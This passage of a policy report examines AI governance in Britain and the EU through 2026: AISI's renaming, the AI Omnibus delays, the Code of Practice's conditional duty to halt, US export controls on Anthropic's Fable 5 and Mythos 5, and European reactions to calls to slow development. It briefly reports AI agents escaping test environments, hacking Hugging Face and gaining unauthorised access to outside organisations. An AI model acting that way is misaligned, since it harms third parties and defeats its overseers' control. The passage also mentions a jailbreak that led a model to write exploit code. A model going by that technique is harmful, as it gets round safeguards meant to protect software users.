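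Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) thought it was a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that these models have security flaws and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would give unsafe systems official approval, and she wanted independent evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

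The first part of this criticism goes beyond what the government announced. Kyle described the work with the defence laboratory as assessing what advanced AI can do in sensitive areas of science, and he didn't say that AISI would clear systems for military use. AISI also says it never endorses a model as safe, and it reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

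Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer. AISI relies on developers for access, takes money from OpenAI for its alignment fund and conducts joint research with Google DeepMind. Its Trends Report shows that one company's safeguards took about ten times as long to defeat as another's, but it names neither company. AISI has reason to be discreet, since a developer it embarrassed might refuse it access. But the public cannot tell which company has the weaker safeguards, and a developer that halted because of a bad test result could not count on AISI to confirm the result publicly.

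A second criticism is that the government removed from the institute's remit harms that affect many people now, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans. This is a fair criticism of the remit, since Kyle offered no other body with comparable access to frontier models to take on this work. In practice, less was probably lost than the change of remit suggests, because bias had not been a prominent part of AISI's published testing. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, compared the renaming with the American turn away from caution under President Trump. The comparison fits the announcement better than AISI's research, because the institute added programmes on society and alignment in the following months.

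Defenders can argue that the new name helped AISI survive. Ministers rarely want to cut spending on national security, and an American administration that disliked talk of "AI safety" might still cooperate with a security agency. AISI had reason to want that cooperation, since its research agenda lists the US government among the main audiences for its findings.

The funding record only partly supports this argument. Eight months after the renaming, DSIT still planned a lower budget. The large increase came after the incidents of 2026, when the government had a new reason to spend, though the security label may also have helped then. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the £120 million among more than £415 million for AI security, and techUK, which had asked for more AISI funding, called it a "welcome win".

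AISI continued to test leading models before release after it was renamed, but Beaumont credited the companies' cooperation to the quality of its evaluations and didn't mention the name. The new name also didn't prevent a 2026 dispute over AISI's access to American models.

### Name, remit and practice

The change was most visible in the institute's name, though the effect of the renaming has partly faded. By the end of 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name. But when the British government announced its new spending in October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he wanted Britain to lead the world in "AI safety and security", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

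The meaning of "security" has also widened to include loss of control, which the government would have called a safety problem in 2023. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents of AI agents going rogue.

The remit did change, although Kyle suggested otherwise. It no longer covered bias, and AISI gained the criminal misuse team and an explicit instruction to test models from every country. Kyle made these changes by announcement. He did not need a vote in Parliament because AISI did not yet have a basis in law, although it had said in November 2024 that the government planned to give it one.

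In practice there was much more continuity, and Kyle was mostly right about this. AISI kept its main areas of testing, made the grants it had promised and expanded its work on alignment and on risks to society. If Google DeepMind halted because it feared losing control of a model, the government would have specialists able to examine the claim. They have worked with the lab on related questions since late 2025, including how to monitor a model's written reasoning. The government is therefore more likely to take such a halt seriously than its refusal to sign in Paris would suggest. If the lab halted because of bias, ministers would have to look for advice elsewhere.

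## The delay and simplification of the EU AI Act

Britain's technology secretary could change AISI's remit with a press release and a letter to Parliament, but the EU needed a new law to change the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start, and postponed those rules by 12 or 16 months. It did not change the start dates of the rules for general-purpose models, which would matter most if Google DeepMind or Mistral halted.

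### The pressure for delay

The main argument for loosening the Act was competitiveness. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on the EU's economy that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in advanced technology, partly because companies faced overlapping and inconsistent rules, including those on AI and data protection. He also blamed a lack of investment in young companies, and did not present the AI Act as the main obstacle.

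The Commission's first concession was on a separate law, the AI liability directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people win compensation for harm from AI. The directive would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful result. In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen defended the AI Act at the Paris summit, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

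On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, signed it, as did the heads of Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral was asking to delay duties that would apply to its own models a month later.

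The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported in September that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, opposed delaying the Act but stressed that technical standards had to be ready and national authorities in place. Neither condition was met in time, and two months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

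The companies got only part of what they asked for. Their letter's influence is also hard to judge, because the standards would have been late anyway.

### From proposal to law

Technical standards tell a company in detail how to meet a legal requirement, such as how to test a system's accuracy. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it has to devise its own method and risk getting it wrong. The preamble to the Omnibus cites the late standards, the slow creation of national authorities and the extra costs that would result as reasons for the delay.

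The draft the European Union released on 19 November 2025 was part of a larger package that also covered data protection and cookies. The Commission estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure is a poor measure of the value of delaying the AI Act, because it covers much more than AI and leaves out any harm people might suffer during the delay.

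Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records that the governments' representatives confirmed the text on 13 May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. They had to hurry because the original dates would have applied if the new law had come into force after 2 August.

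The table shows the main changes that Parliament and the Council made to the Commission's proposal.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | After a Commission decision that standards and guidance were ready, and by 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, whether or not standards are ready |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage training | Companies must support training but need not guarantee a result |
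| Systems in a sensitive field that their provider considers low-risk | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Extra time until 2 February 2027 | Extra time until 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | New bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery | Stays under the Act's high-risk rules | Moves mostly to the EU's machinery law |

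The fixed dates give companies certainty, but the rules can't start early even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, companies can make the same argument for a second delay.

The final law is stricter than the proposal on training, registration, content marking and deepfakes. Its training rule is still weaker than the original rule, which had required companies since February 2025 to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. This is the clearest case of the Omnibus relaxing a duty that companies already had to meet.

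### A recruitment tool and a medical device

The AI Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use. From 2 August 2026, the original law would have required a company that sold software for ranking job applicants to manage the risk of errors and discrimination, check the quality of its data, allow a person to oversee the rankings and register the system. The Omnibus delayed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant whom the software rejects unfairly can still use discrimination and data protection law, but the company may not have made the checks that could have prevented the mistake.

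The delay's effect can last much longer than 16 months. The Act exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launches its recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the new date extends it to high-risk systems launched during the 16-month delay. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

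The delay is 12 months for AI built into a regulated product. For example, if an insulin pump contains software that prevents a dangerous dose, and medical device law requires an outside body to assess the pump, the high-risk duties for that software move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The manufacturer must still comply with medical device law during the delay, so a patient loses less from it than a job applicant, whose protection depends more heavily on the AI Act.

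The Omnibus also narrows the group of products that count as high-risk. Software that only makes a product more convenient to use no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify which of the Act's requirements manufacturers can skip because product law already protects people equally well. The Commission must write comparable AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

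### The objections to the Omnibus

In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions described the Commission's digital plans as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their concern was about data protection, which the AI Omnibus leaves largely to other laws. Digital rights groups also objected to the AI proposal itself, arguing that without registration, a company could decide its system was not high-risk and nobody outside would know.

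Parliament and the Council partly accepted the point about registration, but not the objection to the delay. The Commission's case for a delay is fairly good in the short term, because a rule protects few people if companies don't know how to follow it and no authority can check. But governments had known the deadline since 2024 and were at fault for the missing authorities. By postponing the rules, the EU made job applicants and borrowers bear some of the consequences of that failure.

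None of this would much help a developer decide whether to halt. The high-risk rules cover AI used in particular jobs and products, while a frontier developer is more likely to halt because of its model's general capabilities.

### New bans and a larger AI Office

The Omnibus added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that create realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and one on systems that create child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system designed for these purposes. It also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless the generator has reasonable safeguards. Companies may still develop a model that can make such images, because the ban applies only to sale and use.

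The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that breaching the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. On 2 December 2026, the day the bans began, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

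The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, more responsibility for finished products. The office is now solely responsible for most systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, including a chatbot that Google or Mistral builds on its own model. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

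For systems such as Mistral's own chatbot, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give it access to the AI. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. The French government therefore has little formal control over how the Act applies to the chatbot. If Mistral withdrew it for safety reasons, the right to examine it would belong to the AI Office in Brussels.

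### The rules that kept their dates

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU also kept the original dates for the duties on systemic risk, so it went ahead with its rules on catastrophic risk while delaying those on recruitment software.

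The Commission can take several steps against a model's developer:

- It can demand documents and other information.
- It can evaluate the model itself, with help from outside experts, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
- It can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market.
- It can fine the developer.

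*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described the third power as a power to restrict market access. Legally, it is a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine.

The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Although a withdrawal at its request would not be a halt, the Commission could hardly object in principle if a developer chose to withhold such a model. It could still complain about the effect on European customers or doubt that the model was dangerous.

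To support its investigations, the Commission has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for employees to report violations. The channel could be useful if employees believed their company was releasing a model that its own tests showed to be unsafe.

### The Code of Practice and unacceptable risk

The Act gives little detail on how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

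Google and Mistral both signed the Code. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names them on the Commission's published list, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral signed in the same summer that it asked for a two-year delay to the duties the Code helps companies meet. The two decisions are compatible because, once the Commission had refused a delay, Mistral needed a way to comply, and the Code offered a predictable one.

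The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, is the part that bears on a halt. Its fourth commitment requires a signatory to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. The signatory must then determine whether its model stays within that level and decide on that basis whether to continue the model's development, release or use.

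The company normally sets its limits as tiers of risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. One tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The company also has to leave a safety margin, because tests can miss an ability and safeguards can fail.

A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it finds that they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must do the following before it proceeds:

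1. Withhold the model from the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.
2. Add protections, such as stronger safeguards against misuse or better security for the model's weights.
3. Identify and analyse the risks again, and decide whether they are now acceptable.

If the risks are still unacceptable after the third step, the company has to repeat the process. The Code doesn't limit the number of rounds, so a company that never found adequate protections could never release the model.

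This amounts to a conditional duty to halt, and it is stricter than the Seoul promise in one respect, because signatories rely on the Code to show the Commission that they comply with a binding law. A company that found a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway would have trouble claiming that it had met its legal duty to reduce systemic risks.

But the duty has large gaps. As with the Seoul promise, the company chooses its own limits, and it also runs most of the tests. It can respond to a dangerous result by restricting access instead of calling a full halt, if it judges that to be enough. The Commission can challenge these judgements, but it would have to show they were wrong, and the company knows far more about the model.

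A company can also refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025. The Act would still apply to its models, but the company would not have accepted the Code's specific rule on when to proceed.

The Commission might also know little about an early halt. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on a model's risks before releasing the model, so a company that stopped during training might never have to submit one. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could therefore know that the model existed without knowing why the company had stopped training it.

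### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

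During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen confirmed what the requests were about but did not name the companies.

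Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Virkkunen also mentioned Google DeepMind when she described loss-of-control incidents to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. The Commission has not said whether it sent Google a request.

The incidents led to a dispute over what the Act covers. Lawyers argued that its exemption for research and development covers a model that a company is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This reading is plausible, because an attack on outsiders is no longer just research. But a court might reject it, because the exemption depends on the stage a model has reached rather than on what the model does.

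Signatories to the Code have promised to stop development if a risk is unacceptable. But while a model stays inside the company, the Commission may not be able to enforce that promise by requiring a pause in training or a halt to internal use. Its legal position is much stronger once the model is on the market.

The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people. An earlier report, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, counted 40 people working on AI safety across the whole office. Britain's AISI has a much larger technical staff but, unlike the AI Office, has no legal powers over developers. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no staffing level or budget.

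By early December 2026, no fine or market restriction against a model's developer had been publicly reported. The enforcement record so far shows that the Commission asks questions when something goes wrong, but not how far it will go to remove a dangerous model from the market.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quoted Virkkunen in October as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She worried that competition would push companies to release products they had not tested enough. But she also suggested that warnings about AI's dangers could be part of a company's marketing. If a developer withheld a model, she would probably support the decision in principle but want evidence that the danger was real.

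## American models withheld from Europe and Britain in 2026

In June 2026, European users lost access to two of the most capable AI models three days after their release, because the US government barred foreigners from using them. In September, anonymous sources told reporters that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. Both cases show how officials react when a model they rely on stops being available, although neither was a halt, because no local developer had decided to stop on safety grounds.

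### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI in cyber defence.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*,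 a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this gave attackers nothing new, because less capable models could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had examined the safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

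On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 or Fable 5 abroad, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. American organisations regained Mythos 5, the stronger cyber tool, before Anthropic's foreign partners, whose access Anthropic was still negotiating when the controls ended.

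During the talks Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, so that officials could test them before a broad release. American officials talked about more than safety when they described the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security, and that Lutnick wrote of ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Allies therefore had some reason to suspect that the order was not only a response to a jailbreak.

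### What European users lost

Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). But Fable 5 had been available to them for only three days, and they could still use Anthropic's earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The Dutch technology site IO+ argued in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that the immediate economic damage would be limited because companies had not had time to build a business around the new models.

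The loss was potentially more serious in cyber defence, where Mythos 5 was meant to find weaknesses before attackers did. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that the order cut off. It also reports that ENISA was still negotiating for access to Mythos days earlier, so the agency may not have had access yet.

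AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so Britain knew something about the model, but this role gave it no power to keep the model available.

The political reaction was much larger than the practical loss. European officials had long known that Washington could cut them off, but it had never done so with a frontier model. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies technology regulation, told Nolan that people had always known about this dependence but had "never really felt" it.

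### The response in Brussels, London and Paris

The European Commission accepted that the models raised a real security problem. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said they were useful for cyber defence but raised serious concerns that needed attention, and that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen made a similar objection, saying Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

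This objection would not apply to a developer that withheld a dangerous model from all its customers. Regnier called the risks a "shared challenge" and didn't argue that Europeans were entitled to a model whatever its risks. His position is compatible with supporting a halt that treats Europeans like everyone else. The Commission nevertheless tried to get the models back, and held talks with the White House about access.

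Keir Starmer's government also lobbied Washington, seeking an exemption for Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The reported answer, that there was "zero chance", comes from one anonymous source quoted in the Telegraph. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide, as it eventually did.

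AI minister Kanishka Narayan publicly treated the suspension as a matter of military strength. He said the most capable models already determined who won in drone warfare and cyber security, and that the central question for British defence was one of "our AI capability". Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. In their reported remarks, neither man addressed whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

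In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for president in 2027, called the order a wake-up call. Their remarks show the pressure on the French government, though neither was speaking for it. The French AI and Digital Council warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that cutting off access to foreign services was becoming normal practice, and it asked for more European autonomy. Many reactions across Europe focused on Mistral, the EU's strongest developer, although its models lagged behind the American ones.

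### Digital sovereignty and the money for it

Most officials concluded that Europe was too dependent on decisions made in Washington. They proposed digital sovereignty as the remedy, meaning a state's ability to use and control the technology it depends on without another state's permission. The suspension gave them a vivid argument for it, but the main policies predated the suspension.

The Commission had published its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package includes proposals for a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission wanted €422 billion of investment over a decade in areas from chips to open-source software, but had not confirmed where the money would come from.

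Critics doubted that the package would change much. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure for weakening it.

Britain's equivalent is a £500 million sovereign AI fund. The government was already interested in sovereignty before the suspension, and its Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement with Anthropic by February 2025. Sovereignty then included good relations with an American supplier, but the US government showed in June 2026 that such an agreement could not guarantee access. Narayan said that month that access to AI capability was essential to national security and technological sovereignty, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*,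 which is an argument for spending of this kind.

The fund is too small to replace a frontier developer by itself. Mistral, which trails the leaders, was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion in a single round, about five times the size of the fund. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU share computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada and Australia. This would spread the cost, but each country would depend on its partners' decisions instead of Washington's.

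Wachter questioned whether Europe should try to match the American systems. She argued that if they were only a few percentage points better, smaller and more efficient models might serve Europe well enough. She also thought the fear of being left behind helped the companies selling the technology. Governments that accepted her view would lose less when a frontier developer paused. Most of the politicians who reacted in June wanted Europe to build its own advanced models faster, and a halt by Mistral would hinder that.

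### The reports about British testers

In September the dispute moved from using American models to testing them. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let AISI test it first, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

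AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in writing to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had access to Mythos 5.1. He did not say whether the company or the US government had decided to withhold the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every leading American model.

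On 7 September Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members were unavailable.

The second report is less certain. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that anonymous sources told Politico the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The sources attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. An unnamed senior US official defended the practice on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said it applied to every new frontier model.

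The report is plausible because in June the same office had helped ask OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The official's claim that the policy covered every new model is harder to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless the American review had finished by then. Outsiders can't easily check, because the White House shows its framework for evaluating models only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House calls participation voluntary, but a company that had seen the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models might not feel free to refuse.

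AISI neither confirmed nor denied the September request. A spokesperson said only that it was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

### The resumption of testing

On 12 October, in a speech mostly about cyber defence, Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's new frontier model. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as the end of an American block on foreign testers. Ministers have never confirmed such a block, as The Indian Express pointed out.

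It is also unclear from the announcement what access Britain had regained. Narayan named only a Google model, while the September reports concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models as a result of conversations with the Americans, which suggests access had been in some doubt. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

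That warning also applies to Google DeepMind. The lab has an American owner, so the US official's reason for reviewing models first would cover Gemini. If the lab withheld a model because of a dangerous test result, AISI might need the US government's goodwill to examine it.

### How far the cases resemble a halt

The table compares the interruptions with a safety delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026.

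| Interruption | Who decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The US government ordered a ban on foreign users; Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone | National security |
| Mythos 5.1 withheld from AISI, September | Not publicly known | None given by Anthropic |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models withheld from AISI, September | The White House reportedly asked the companies | American testing first |
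| Next stage of Anthropic's latest model, November | Anthropic | Stronger safety |

In June Anthropic denied that the danger justified the order, and argued that the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Ministers who wanted the model back could therefore cite its developer. If a developer called a halt, it would itself be warning of the danger, and ministers would have to challenge its technical judgement before pressing it to resume.

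Resentment of Washington also explains much of the reaction. If Mistral halted, no foreign government would have ordered it, and French officials could speak to the company directly. They might be less angry, but they could also press for resumption more easily than Starmer, who needed an answer from the White House.

In June, users lost a finished product, as they would if a developer withdrew a released model. If a developer paused training instead, the loss would emerge slowly, as competitors improved, and politicians would have less reason to react within days.

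The November delay is the only halt in the table. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the delay would last six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Two days earlier, Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, had asked Amodei how concerned he was about the pace of progress, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. But Anthropic's host government is the United States, so Burnham could encourage caution at the company without risking the growth of a British lab.

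## European replies to the September 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal that the leading AI companies slow down together. Anthropic had not yet announced the delay to its own next model, which came in November. European officials and companies replied to the proposal within a week. France's finance minister, Germany's digital ministry and most of the companies that commented were hostile, while Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was in favour. These replies are the closest recorded test of how continental governments would receive a halt, although they concerned an American company's call for others to slow down too.

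### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models became that powerful could greatly reduce the danger.

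He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among companies in democracies.** Frontier developers would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
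3. **International coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Anthropic's only commitment was to host outside evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Infobae pointed out that this lets outsiders watch a company but doesn't slow it down, and that every real slowdown in the plan depended on others.

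Coordination between companies could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products. Amodei therefore wanted the US government to grant an antitrust waiver. A US waiver would not bind the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law and could still object to an agreement that affected European customers.

For the international step, he suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are safe, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

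Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

### The November sequel

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and slow frontier progress more generally. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

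By then Anthropic had, on its own, delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

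The delay to pretraining and the pause in releases were both halts, but Anthropic announced them more than ten weeks after the European replies. In September, Europeans were judging a company that had asked its competitors to slow down but had not yet publicly done so itself.

### The French finance minister and the German digital ministry

*Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, Reuters, 18 September 2026) includes many of the continental replies. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, told Reuters he could clearly see the American companies' self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place".

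Lescure was talking about motives. In the quoted remark, he didn't say whether Amodei was right about the danger, or what a company should do if its own tests show a model is unsafe. He was also speaking as economy minister, so officials who deal with national security may have reacted differently.

Germany's digital affairs ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. In the remarks Loeve and colleagues reported, it did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Amodei had not proposed stopping, which he also thought infeasible. The ministry's answer does not rule out a slower pace, or a pause by one company over one model. But it shows that the ministry's first concern was Europe's dependence on others, which a halt by a European developer would worsen.

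### Von der Leyen's speech

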